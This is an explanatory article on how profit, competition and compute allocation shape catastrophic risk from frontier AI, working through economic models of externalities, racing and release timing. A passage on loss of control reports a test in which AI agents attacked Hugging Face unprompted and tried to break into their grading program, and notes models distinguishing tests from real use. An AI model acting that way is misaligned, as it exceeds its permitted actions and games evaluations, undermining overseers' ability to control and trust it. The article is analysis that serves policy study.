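# Profit, Competition and Catastrophic Risk in the Development of Advanced AI

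## How frontier AI is paid for, and the argument that profit makes it dangerous

Frontier AI companies train AI models that are the most capable yet, or close to it, and earn money by letting other people use them. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Training these models costs billions of dollars a year, so most of the work happens in firms that must attract capital, win customers and stay ahead of rivals. Critics of these firms, and several people who run them, argue that these pressures make AI development faster and less careful than it should be. They worry about a catastrophe, by which they mean mass death, a lasting loss of human control over AI, or human extinction.

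### What the companies sell and what they buy

A model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from training on huge amounts of data rather than from rules that engineers wrote by hand. People pay a monthly subscription for a chat assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude. Businesses pay by volume to connect a model to their own software or to run agents, which are models that carry out long tasks such as programming with little supervision. Every answer from a model takes a noticeable amount of computing power ("compute"), whereas running an ordinary program once more costs almost nothing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that OpenAI took in about $6 billion between August and December 2025 and spent about $4 billion on compute to serve its customers.

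The other large expense is training the next model. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that Anthropic had $4.5 billion in revenue and $9.7 billion in total expenses in 2025. Training models took $4.1 billion of that spending and serving customers took $2.7 billion, which leaves roughly $2.9 billion for salaries and everything else. Revenue and compute spending have both grown enormously since then.

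The companies differ in legal form. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public purpose. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before selling shares to the public, gives that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. OpenAI's business is also a public benefit corporation, controlled by a nonprofit foundation. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, contrasts this multi-entity structure with Anthropic's single entity. Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, is part of Alphabet, and Meta runs its own laboratory. Alphabet and Meta are ordinary listed corporations that can pay for AI with advertising revenue. xAI belongs to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which sold shares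 to the public in June 2026 (Parekh, *AI*, 2026).

### One stock of compute, three uses

The same chips can answer customers' questions, train a more capable model, or run experiments on whether a model is safe to release. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a company that divides a committed stock of compute among customers, capability research and safety research. Giving more to safety research leaves less for customers or capability research. If the compute comes from customers, they get less service, but new capabilities arrive on the same dates. If it comes from capability research, new capabilities arrive later, which gives safety researchers longer to learn before each new level but also exposes the world to the risks of the current level for longer.

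The share of compute that now goes to safety looks small. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its research and development compute in the week of July 13–20, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). If the same share held in 2025, safety work used roughly $250 million of that year's $4.1 billion in research and development compute. To double that amount, Anthropic could have taken 9 percent of the compute that served customers, which brought in about $410 million at that year's ratio of sales to serving costs. Or it could have taken about 6 percent of the compute that went into capability and accepted a delay to its next model.

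A company can buy more chips. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, against $433 million for all of 2023. But each new chip can also be used for serving paying customers, capability research or safety research, so an hour of safety research on it still takes an hour away from one of the other two.

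The 6 percent figure should be read with some caution because it covers one week, comes from the company itself, and depends on what counts as safety. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a way for auditors to check such disclosures. It would count any work that raises capability as capability research, even if the work also makes models safer. To show what a disclosure could look like, the paper uses made-up numbers for a company under no limits, with 66 percent of all compute going to capability research, 19 percent to serving customers, 4 percent to research with little effect on capability, and another 4 percent to programs that watch for misuse. Compute figures also leave out some safety effort, which includes any money, compute or time spent on lowering the chance that a model causes serious harm. A month's delay for testing therefore counts, even if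 the chips are busy with other work.

In Gan's baseline, a rule that moves compute from customers to safety, mostly early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe to 51 percent if one assumes it is 75 percent at full speed, and to 14 percent if one assumes it is 25 percent. Gan calculates these probabilities from the hazard, which is the rate at which a catastrophe can occur per unit of time, given that it has not occurred yet. If *H* is the hazard added up over a whole period, the probability of a catastrophe in that period is 1 − e^(−*H*). The rule roughly halves *H* in both cases, from 1.39 to 0.71 in the first and from 0.29 to 0.15 in the second. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the probability by less than one percentage point more.

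In this model, most of the gain comes from using the chips differently, with capabilities arriving on the same dates, which suggests that speed is not the whole problem. But this result depends on assumptions about how much safety research achieves per unit of compute, which nobody knows well.

### Three routes to catastrophe

The most familiar route is misuse, in which someone uses a model to do deliberate harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, records that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The other main worry is cyberattacks. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a proposal for legislation, warns that frontier models can now find critical software vulnerabilities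 at large scale. Defenders can use this ability to repair systems, but attackers can use it against hospitals and the energy grid.

Loss of control means that AI systems act against their developers' intentions and the developers cannot stop or correct them. A small-scale warning came in July 2026, when a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Nobody had asked the agents to attack those targets, and they also tried to break into the program that graded their performance. The damage was minimal. Discussing the incident that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), fears that in six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Testing may not catch such faults in advance.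 Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed.

Failures can also spread because so many people depend on the same few models. Bengio and colleagues counted at least 700 million weekly users of the leading systems early in 2026. If a bank, a hospital and a power company all run software on one model, a flaw in that model is present in all three on the same day, and a backup that uses the same model is no backup. Most failures of this kind would be outages. They become catastrophic when the thing that fails is a power grid for weeks on end, or the defence against an attack of one of the other kinds. (Bengio and colleagues' own category of "systemic risks" is a different matter: it covers effects on jobs and on human autonomy.)

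None of these outcomes has a fixed probability. Amodei objected to describing AI development as a dice roll with set odds in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Whether someone can misuse a model depends on the safeguards its developers install and how they test them. Whether the developers lose control of it depends on how carefully they train it, how well they can examine its internal workings, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. A company has to give something up to take each of these precautions, so its incentives affect the risk.

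### The argument in five premises

The case against the profit motive has five premises:

1. Safety effort costs money or time.
2. The company bears only part of the loss from a catastrophe.
3. Being first brings a large reward.
4. Investors and lenders penalise restraint.
5. Customers, courts and governments do not yet correct for this.

The conclusion is that companies develop AI faster and less carefully than society, or even they themselves, would want.

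The division of compute supports the first premise. The claim about losses rests on what economists call an externality, a harm or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than those who make it. A factory that dumps waste into a river saves money, while the towns downstream bear the damage. A company whose model helps someone start a pandemic may go bankrupt, but it can lose no more than it owns, and the losses to everyone else have no such limit.

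The reward for being first matters because of rivals. Suppose two companies each choose to be careful or fast. If both are careful, each can expect to earn 6. If both are fast, each can expect 3, because a catastrophe is more likely and would ruin them too. If only one is fast, it takes most of the market and can expect 8, while the careful one can expect 1. Going fast therefore earns more whatever the rival does (8 rather than 6 if the rival is careful, 3 rather than 1 if it is fast). So both go fast and expect 3, although both would prefer 6. Their choices form an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. The example also shows a race to the bottom, in which each firm lowers its safety effort because others do, until all are less careful than they would jointly choose to be.

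This result depends heavily on the payoff of 8 for going fast while the rival is careful. If that payoff were 5, a company that expected its rival to be careful would do best to be careful too. Both going fast would still be an equilibrium, since 3 is more than 1, but both being careful would also be one, and trust between the companies might be enough to reach it. Whether there is a race therefore depends on how large the reward for being first is and how much a catastrophe would cost the company that causes it.

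Investors and lenders can make restraint even harder. A company that has promised to pay for years of compute needs customers to keep buying, and Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time.

The conclusion has two independent parts. The first is that companies may be less careful than society would want simply because outsiders bear most of the loss, which would be true even of a monopoly. The second is that companies may be less careful than they themselves would want, which requires competitors and a prize. An agreement among the companies could stop them from harming one another, but it would not by itself protect outsiders, whose losses appear in nobody's accounts. Someone who is unconvinced by the argument about racing therefore still has to answer the one about harm to outsiders.

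The word "yet" in the last premise is important. Bengio and colleagues found that 12 companies published or updated frameworks in 2025 for managing the risks of their most capable models, that most risk management remained voluntary, and that a few jurisdictions were beginning to turn some practices into law. They write that governments hesitate because acting early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed. Amodei's June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which shares its title with his company's proposal, lists laws in California, New York and Illinois that require developers to disclose safety practices. A company can meet such a requirement while putting little effort into safety. Anthropic backed these laws, but Amodei now considers disclosure insufficient.

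### Who makes the argument, and two claims it does not need

The most prominent statement of the argument comes from inside the industry. In September 2026 Amodei listed loss of control, misuse and economic disruption as risks of AI and wrote that a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives" can make them "more acute". This claim is weaker than the five premises together, because it is only that commercial incentives can worsen risks that exist anyway. Amodei thinks competition can also produce a "race to the top", in which companies try to outdo one another on safety. He proposes that the industry slow down together.

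In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) quotes Amodei's sentence, answers "Yes, absolutely", and then applies it to Amodei himself. Karpf believes that Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to commercial ambition, since Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares to the public. Karpf also thinks the proposals would all benefit Anthropic. That is a reason to examine the remedies closely, but a weaker reason to doubt the diagnosis, because Karpf agrees with it and has nothing to sell.

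The argument holds even if every executive cares about safety, though some may not, and people often hear it as an accusation that executives don't care. *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026), a hostile commentary that treats talk of extinction as marketing, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all agreed with Amodei's essay within hours. It also reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads work on alignment (making AI systems pursue what their developers intend) at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10 percent. These people kept building AI. In the example of the two companies, each would also keep building, however much its leaders feared a catastrophe, as long as slowing down alone meant losing the market without slowing its rival.

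Anthropic has taken a similar position. In June 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that the company would pause development only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a blogger's close reading of the prospectus, found the same condition attached to slowing down. It also found a claim that the business would lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. However, Amodei's November essay lists voluntary steps by Anthropic, so the condition is not absolute.

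The argument that profit makes AI dangerous allows that markets sometimes supply enough safety. Companies spend money on safety, and some of that spending is profitable. A bank will pay more for a coding agent that does not delete its records, and will drop a supplier whose agent does. It has far less reason to pay extra for a filter that stops some other user from designing a pathogen, because nearly all of the protection goes to other people.

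## Losses the company does not bear

Suppose an AI company worth $1.5 trillion could delay a release to improve its filter against pathogen design. The delay would cost the company $5 billion and cut the chance of a $20 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. This would reduce society's expected losses by $20 billion (0.001 × $20 trillion), four times the cost of the delay. But the company can lose no more than its own value, so the delay would reduce its shareholders' expected losses by only $1.5 billion (0.001 × $1.5 trillion). Because that is less than the $5 billion cost, the company would release now.

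In this example, the company and society agree on how likely the harm is and how large it would be, but they want different things because $18.5 trillion of the loss falls on other people. Economists call such a company judgment-proof because the harm it can cause exceeds its assets, so the threat of having to pay damages deters it too little.

Even $1.5 billion is a high estimate, since it assumes the disaster wipes the company out. Bengio and colleagues point out that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Harm from AI can be all three. Developers may also share responsibility for it with users and with the firms that build on their models. Suppose a model will cause $100 billion of damage ten years after its release, and courts have a one-in-five chance of tracing the damage to the developer. A company that discounts future money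 at 10 percent a year counts this as a loss of about $7.7 billion today. A society that discounts at 4 percent counts the full damage as a loss of about $68 billion.

### Benefits spill over too

The example has so far left out customers, who also have to wait when a company delays. Many of them value an AI model at more than they pay for it. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, include this gain in an economic model of when to release an AI technology. They begin with a company that has no rivals and whose technology is unsafe with probability λ. A safe technology brings the company a profit of 1 and consumers a gain of *C*. An unsafe one does harm *D*, of which the company pays *L*. The company can release the technology immediately or first spend a period testing, which catches some unsafe technologies.

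In the simplest version, which has one period and no tests, the company releases if its expected profit exceeds its expected liability:

(1 − λ) − λ*L* > 0

Society wants a release if the whole benefit exceeds the whole harm:

(1 − λ)(1 + *C*) − λ*D* > 0

Dividing society's condition by 1 + *C* gives the company's condition, but with *D*/(1 + *C*) in place of *L*. So the two conditions agree only if *L* = *D*/(1 + *C*). This means the harm the company does not pay for, divided by its liability, must equal consumers' gain divided by profit. Choi and colleagues show that the same condition holds when the company can also wait and test.

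Suppose a safe technology earns the company 10 and gives consumers 30, while an unsafe one causes harm of 400. Releasing the technology benefits society in expectation if the chance that it is unsafe is below 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. A company liable for a quarter of the harm, 100, has the same cutoff. If it were liable for all 400, its cutoff would fall to 2.4 percent. It would then hold back a technology with a 5 percent chance of being unsafe, because it would lose 10.5 in expectation by releasing it, although society would gain 18. A fully liable company can be too cautious because it pays for all of the harm but collects only a quarter of the benefit.

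The economist Joshua Gans (2026) reaches a similar view in *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence*, using a different model. In his model, a company can keep attackers away from a new capability while others prepare for it. If wide access is valuable enough, a short preparation period with partial liability can be better than a long one with full liability.

Consumers' gain per dollar of profit is hard to measure. *What is Generative AI Worth?* surveyed American adults on how much money they would want to give up AI chat tools for a month. The average was $98 in July 2025 and $124.50 in March 2026, which implies that the yearly gain to American consumers rose from $116 billion to $172 billion. In a talk on measuring economic well-being, Collis compared a gain of $97 billion in 2024 with about $7 billion of revenue and concluded that consumers got about 93 percent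 of the benefit.

However, revenue is not profit, and a minority of enthusiasts raises the average. The median person in 2026 wanted only $11.40 a month to give up these tools. If every user valued them at that amount, the yearly gain would be about $16 billion. The surveys also measure the value of having the tools at all, whereas a delay withholds only the improvement over the current model, and only for a while.

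Spillovers of this kind can change whether the delay in the first example is worthwhile for society. If customers gain three dollars for every dollar of profit, the delay costs them $15 billion and the company $5 billion. The total of $20 billion equals the damage the delay prevents, so society has no reason to prefer it. The company still refuses some delays that would benefit society, but only those that would cost it between $1.5 billion and $5 billion.

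The benefits cannot close the gap for the worst disasters, though. If others gain three dollars for every dollar the company gains, the company needs to bear a quarter of the harm. Its value of $1.5 trillion is enough to do that only for disasters of up to $6 trillion. Using Collis's figures, and treating revenue as profit, the limit rises to about $22 trillion. A disaster that killed most people alive would far exceed both limits.

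Choi and colleagues also assume that the company can withdraw an unsafe technology after one period, which fits such disasters badly because nobody can withdraw a technology that has already escaped human control. In their model, an early release also serves as an experiment. If both periods matter equally, tests are worth waiting for only if they catch more than half of unsafe technologies. Without the option to withdraw, the rule for liability stays the same, but there is no longer a reason to release the technology early to learn whether it is safe, and a weaker test can be worth the wait.

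### Safety research that rivals can copy

Spillovers also lead companies to spend too little on learning how to make models safe. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), the text of a lecture by the minister Andrew Leigh, explains that a more capable model brings profit or strategic advantage to whoever builds it, whereas much of the benefit of defensive work goes to rivals and future generations.

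A hypothetical safety technique costs $100 million to develop. It would save each of four similar companies $40 million in expected losses and the public another $200 million. The total benefit is $360 million, but a company that develops the technique alone gets only $40 million of it and loses money. The four would profit if they split the cost, since together they would save $160 million. If one company developed it and charged the others for it, some might decide to go without.

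Rivals copy capability research as well, but a company can earn a great deal of revenue from a better model in the few months before they do. Keeping a safety technique to itself for that long mostly leaves other companies' models dangerous for longer. A company has some reason to share what it learns about safety, because a disaster at a rival could hurt it too.

Some of the benefit of a provider's safety spending also goes to its customers. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyses a provider whose model several competing firms use in their own products. In one example, the firms are travel agencies that use a chatbot, which might give travellers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. Safety training by the provider helps all the agencies, but each agency bargains over the fee it pays, so the provider gets only part of what the safer model is worth to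 them. A provider that gets half of the gain will stop spending once another dollar on safety yields less than two dollars of benefit. Tsoy finds that the provider may therefore invest less in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit, while competition generally pushes the firms that use the model to invest more than would maximise it.

Tsoy's analysis covers everyday errors and leaves out catastrophes. The provider can recover some of its spending on everyday errors through fees, but it cannot collect fees from the strangers whom a pathogen filter protects.

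### How fast is too fast

Whether a company is moving too fast depends on how much danger society should accept in return for the benefits of AI. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, works out what standard economic assumptions imply. In the simpler of two models, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year but brings a 1 percent chance of human extinction for each year of use. Jones chose these numbers for illustration. Society should keep using AI as long as

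*v* < *g*/δ

where *g* is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk, and *v* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. In the United States *v* is about 6, because people value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume about $40,000. With these numbers *g*/δ is 10, so society should start using AI. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to a year's consumption, and society should stop when *v* reaches 10.

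How soon that happens depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls, which economists describe with a number called γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When γ is 2 or 3, well-being has an upper limit, however much people consume. In the other model, society faces a single risk of extinction when it adopts AI. The last two columns of the table give the largest such risk worth taking, first if AI only speeds up growth and then if it also halves the yearly death rate.

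| γ | Years of AI use | Rise in consumption | Total extinction risk accepted | Largest one-time risk | The same, with death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1.01 for one-time risks) | 40 | 55-fold | 33% | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57-fold | 4% | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27-fold | 2% | 1.9% | 26.5% |

The results are very sensitive to the assumptions. If the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1, *g*/δ falls to 5, which is below 6, and society should not use the technology at all, whatever its γ. Longer lives matter so much because they count in the same units as the risk, so a person who expects AI to cure cancer is weighing one risk of dying against another.

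Two people could therefore agree that AI has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone and still disagree about whether to build it. Some of what looks like recklessness in an AI company may come from valuing the benefits differently. But Jones leaves safety research out of these calculations and notes that it may be best to wait while the risk can still fall. If the risk is below the cutoff, building the technology is better than never having it, but not necessarily better than having it a year later with half the risk.

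### Would the owners not die too?

An obvious objection is that a company's owners have a strong reason to avoid human extinction. As If Anyone Builds It's *Making Sense of the Death Race*, a web page from writers who expect superhuman AI to kill everyone, puts it, "If everyone dies, they die too." *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the same point in economic terms. The usual externality falls entirely on third parties, but in the paper's model of a race to build AI, a catastrophe also harms all the competitors.

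The objection is partly right. Suppose a founder owns 2 percent of the $1.5 trillion company, a fortune of $30 billion, and the disaster in the first example is human extinction. The delay lowers her own chance of dying by one in a thousand and costs her $100 million, a third of one percent of her fortune, so she might well accept it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, values a life at $10 million, which implies that an ordinary American would pay $10,000 for the same reduction. Jones's earlier paper also suggests that rich people should be less willing to gamble with their lives, because they gain little from consuming more.

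A founder who accepts delays to reduce the risk is protecting one life, or a few if she counts her family. If she would give up as much as 1 percent of her fortune, she would accept delays that cost the company up to $15 billion. Eight billion people, even if they valued their lives at a tenth of the American figure, would together pay $8 trillion for the same reduction in risk. In the simpler of Jones's two models of growth and extinction, population size makes no difference because everyone shares equally in the growth and the risk, but a founder has a vastly larger share of the profits than other people while still risking only one life.

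In 10 million simulations, Jones calculated how much a society should spend on reducing the risk from AI if its members cared only about themselves and not about future generations. The best amount averaged about 8 percent of GDP a year, but it was zero in a third of the simulations, because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. People outside an AI company have no way to pay it to be careful, so none of what they would be willing to spend reaches the company as revenue.

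Fear of death also restrains owners only if they believe the danger is real. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, assume that developers and regulators hold different beliefs about the risks, and that regulators cannot observe what developers expect. People who think the danger is small are presumably also more likely to start or fund an AI company. Better evidence could correct an owner who underestimates the danger to herself, but it does much less to change a company that already knows the harm will fall on others.

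The objection is weakest for disasters that most people survive. Suppose a delay cuts the chance of a pandemic that would kill 80 million people, about 1 percent of the world, by one in a thousand. The founder's own chance of dying falls by only one in 100,000. At the highest rate she was willing to pay before, that reduction is worth $3 million to her. If the pandemic would also bankrupt the company, the lower chance of it is worth another $30 million to her, but the delay still costs her $100 million. The delay costs the company and its customers $20 billion, yet the lives saved are worth $80 billion in expectation, even if each life is valued at a tenth of the American figure.

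A smaller disaster may also leave the company in business and its owners safe, while outsiders bear part of the losses. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models a firm that decides how much capable AI to deploy when doing so exposes it to cyberattacks. The firm's own losses can be enough to make it deploy less than it would if there were no attacks. But breaches usually harm outsiders too, and when the model includes their losses, the firm never deploys less than is best for society and can deploy more. If outsiders lose four dollars for every dollar the firm loses, a breach that costs the firm $1 billion does $5 billion of damage in all, but the firm considers only its own $1 billion when it decides how much AI to deploy.

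## Why being first can pay more than being careful

The companies in these examples had no rivals. Suppose the $1.5 trillion company that considered delaying its release has a competitor with an equally good model and an equally weak filter against pathogen design. If the company delays, customers may move to the competitor, so the delay could cost much more than $5 billion. It would also prevent less harm, because anyone who wants to design a pathogen could use the competitor's model instead.

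A rival's effect on the decision depends on what Allan Dafoe, a researcher on AI governance, calls competitive pressure, which is how much extra effort raises a competitor's chance of winning. Effort here includes saving time by skipping safety tests. A large prize causes a race only if speed helps to win it. If customers would choose the same supplier whoever released first, competitive pressure would be close to zero even in an enormously valuable market.

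Speed might help a company by giving it a first-mover advantage, the extra profit or market share from building or releasing first. Choi and colleagues give several reasons to expect one in AI. Users' prompts and corrections help a company improve its model, which attracts more users. A company with a better model can use it to write the code for the next one. Customers who switch also lose an AI agent that has learned their habits. The advantage from user data may be small, though, if rivals can get similar data or if more data soon stops helping.

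### Skimping on safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model of this problem. In the model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise succeeds.

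A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when it is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. A company that counts only its shareholders' money could have an enmity near 1 without any ill feeling if losing the race would bankrupt it, because a catastrophe could not cost those shareholders much more.

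In the simplest case, no team knows how capable it or anyone else is, so all of them choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *se*, so the team gains ε*se*/μ in expectation. But if it wins, its AI is now more likely to fail by ε, which costs it ε/*n* in expectation. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

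*se*/μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ/(*en*)

If this formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. When μ and *e* both equal 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 1/2, and the risk of disaster is 50 percent. Five teams each choose 1/5, and the risk is 80 percent.

Extra teams raise the risk. A team gains the same amount by cutting safety however many rivals it has, but with more rivals it is less likely to win, and its carelessness does harm only if it wins. A team in a field of five therefore has less reason to worry about its own safety level than a team in a field of two.

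Competitive pressure in this model is 1/μ. If μ is 3, so that differences in skill matter more than cutting corners, two teams choose complete safety and five teams face a 40 percent risk. Lower enmity, *e*, also reduces the risk. With μ at 1 and *e* at 0.5, two teams again choose complete safety, and the risk with five teams falls from 80 to 60 percent. The model shows how a race can make rational teams careless, but the percentages depend entirely on values that nobody has measured.

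Armstrong and colleagues also found that the risk is lowest when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own. If μ and *e* are 1 and each team knows its own capability, the risk rises from 50 to 67 percent with two teams and from 80 to 83 percent with five. The risk is the same if they also know one another's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak will take risks to catch up, and a leader with a close rival will take risks to stay ahead. AI companies publish test scores for their models, so they are probably closer to knowing one another's capabilities than to knowing nothing.

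### Does each extra rival make the race more dangerous?

Adding teams can lower the risk, even in this model. When each team knows only its own capability, with *e* at 0.5 and μ at 6, the risk falls from about 2 percent with two teams to 0.5 percent with five. Only weak teams take risks under these conditions, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

Polborn (2025) reaches a more general version of this result in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*. In this model, each company decides how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger and increase the company's market share, but the loosest restrictions any company chooses determine the chance of a catastrophe for everyone. A company that is stricter than its most reckless rival can therefore gain market share by loosening its restrictions to match that rival's, without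 adding any risk. In equilibrium, all companies are equally reckless, and the company that values winning most determines how reckless they are.

Let *w* be the value of winning divided by the loss from a catastrophe, and let α measure competitive pressure. Polborn's condition for an equilibrium implies that the incentive to loosen restrictions is proportional to

α(*N* − 1)*w* / (*N*(*N* + *w*))

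where *N* is the number of companies. If winning is worth a fifth of what a catastrophe would cost, this comes to 0.045α with two companies, 0.042α with three and 0.031α with five. Two companies are then the worst case, because in a larger field a small improvement is less likely to decide who wins.

The result reverses if the prize is worth more than the loss. When *w* is 10, the incentive rises from 0.42α with two companies to 0.51α with three and 0.54α with four. A company that would be nearly worthless after losing the race has little left for a catastrophe to destroy, so its *w* is large. For founders who fear for their lives, *w* is smaller. Whether two rivals are more dangerous than four may therefore depend on whether founders base the company's decisions on its finances or on their fear of death.

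In this model, however small the prize or great the fear, there is also a level of competitive pressure (α) above which every company drops all restrictions.

Polborn later co-wrote a paper that reaches the opposite conclusion. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies companies racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people can. Each company divides scarce resources between speed and safety. When more companies share the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

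The difference comes partly from what a company gives up to be careful. In Polborn's earlier model, a careful company gives up strength but no money or staff. In the later one, every dollar or researcher devoted to safety is unavailable for speed. This is closer to the choice real companies make about compute, so the later result is more relevant to AI companies. But the later model holds total resources fixed, and a new AI company usually brings new capital.

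Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether this raises or lowers the chance of catastrophe depends on how many companies there are. With few companies, extra resources can make AGI safer, because the companies spend some of them on safety. Beyond a certain number of companies, extra resources make AGI more dangerous.

### Racing at an expected loss

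Companies expect to gain from achieving AGI only below that same number. Above it, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has negative expected value. UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, published an account of the research in which Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it took part, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

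*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by David Tan, a finance researcher, takes this reasoning to its limit. Two players can each deploy an AI that is worth *V* if it is safe, and the one that deploys first gets all of it. Deployment costs 10. The AI is safe with probability 0.8, and if it is unsafe, both players lose 500. (These numbers are only for illustration.) The leader and the follower can then expect:

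leader: 0.8*V* − 100 − 10

follower: −100

The leader and the follower face the same expected loss of 100 from a catastrophe, so the loss cancels when a player compares the two positions. Leading is better than following whenever *V* exceeds 12.5, but the leader expects a profit only when *V* exceeds 137.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", in which players deploy even though they expect a loss. For example, if *V* is 100, the leader expects −30 and the follower −100.

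Making the catastrophe worse does not discourage anyone in this model. If each player would lose 1,000 instead of 500, leading is still better than following whenever *V* exceeds 12.5, but deployment is now unprofitable until *V* reaches 262.5. The suicide region is therefore larger.

A player who trusts itself more than its rival is even keener to deploy. If the rival's AI would be safe with probability 0.75 instead of 0.8, following carries an expected loss of 125, while leading carries an expected loss of only 110, even when the AI is worth nothing. So a company that fears a catastrophe and believes it is the most careful developer can have a stronger reason to hurry than a company that cares only about money. This may describe some founders of AI companies, several of whom have said they entered the race to make it safer.

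However, the argument only compares leading with following. It leaves out the case where neither player deploys and both get 0, which is better than −30. A player in the suicide region should deploy only if it expects the other to do so. Tan assumes that the race is already under way and that a rival will accelerate by default. Without that assumption, the game is not a prisoner's dilemma, because going fast is no longer the better choice whatever the rival does. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that the real race is not one either.

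The model's result also depends on the winner taking nearly everything. If the follower got 40 percent of the value, the *V* at which players start to prefer leading would rise from 12.5 to 62.5, and if the follower got half, players would never prefer leading. Tan's players are mainly the United States and China, for which losing might mean giving up power permanently. Companies have so far faced a much milder contest. Anthropic, for example, built a large business even though ChatGPT reached the public before Claude did.

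That could change if AI starts to speed up AI research. RAND, a policy research organisation, describes a "decisive economic advantage", in which better AI brings in more money, which pays for still better AI, until followers cannot catch up. A company that expects this will behave as if the winner takes everything, even if it turns out to be wrong.

### Releasing now or testing first

Even a smaller reward for being first can cause a race. Choi and colleagues add a second company to their model of when to release a technology. If both companies release at the same time, they split the market. If only one releases early and its technology proves safe, it keeps more than half of the market after the other enters.

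Suppose a safe technology earns $1 billion per period for whoever sells it. An unsafe one costs its seller $10 billion, and the chance that it is unsafe is 10 percent. The two companies' technologies are so similar that either both are safe or neither is. A test takes one period and catches every unsafe technology, and an early mover keeps 70 percent of the market. The companies' expected profits are as follows:

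| | The company's profit | Its rival's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both test first | $450 million | $450 million |
| Only the company releases now | $530 million | $270 million |
| Only the rival releases now | $270 million | $530 million |
| Both release now | $400 million | $400 million |

Releasing now has an expected loss of $100 million in the first period (0.9 × $1 billion − 0.1 × $10 billion). But a company that is alone in releasing now gains a further 20 percent of the market in the second period, worth $180 million. Each company therefore earns more by releasing now, whatever the other does, and both end up $50 million worse off than if they had both tested. The payoffs have the same pattern as 6, 3, 8 and 1 in the earlier two-company example, but here they follow from a market share and a chance of harm.

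With these numbers, the companies are sure to race only if an early mover keeps more than about 61 percent of the market. If it keeps between 56 and 61 percent, a company wants to release now only if it expects the other to. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by "fear of missing out", and reassuring each company that the other will wait could be enough to stop it. Below 56 percent, both companies test.

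Companies have a stronger incentive to rush when their technologies are similar. If one is safe, the other probably is too, so the first mover is more likely to face a competitor later and to benefit from its head start. AI companies use similar methods and data, which suggests that their risks are correlated.

The same similarity can also make companies wait too long. If tests are unreliable, a company can best learn whether its technology is safe by watching what happens when its rival releases a similar one. Each would like the other to go first, so both may delay. A company may also wait when the technologies are unrelated, hoping that its rival's will fail and leave it the whole market.

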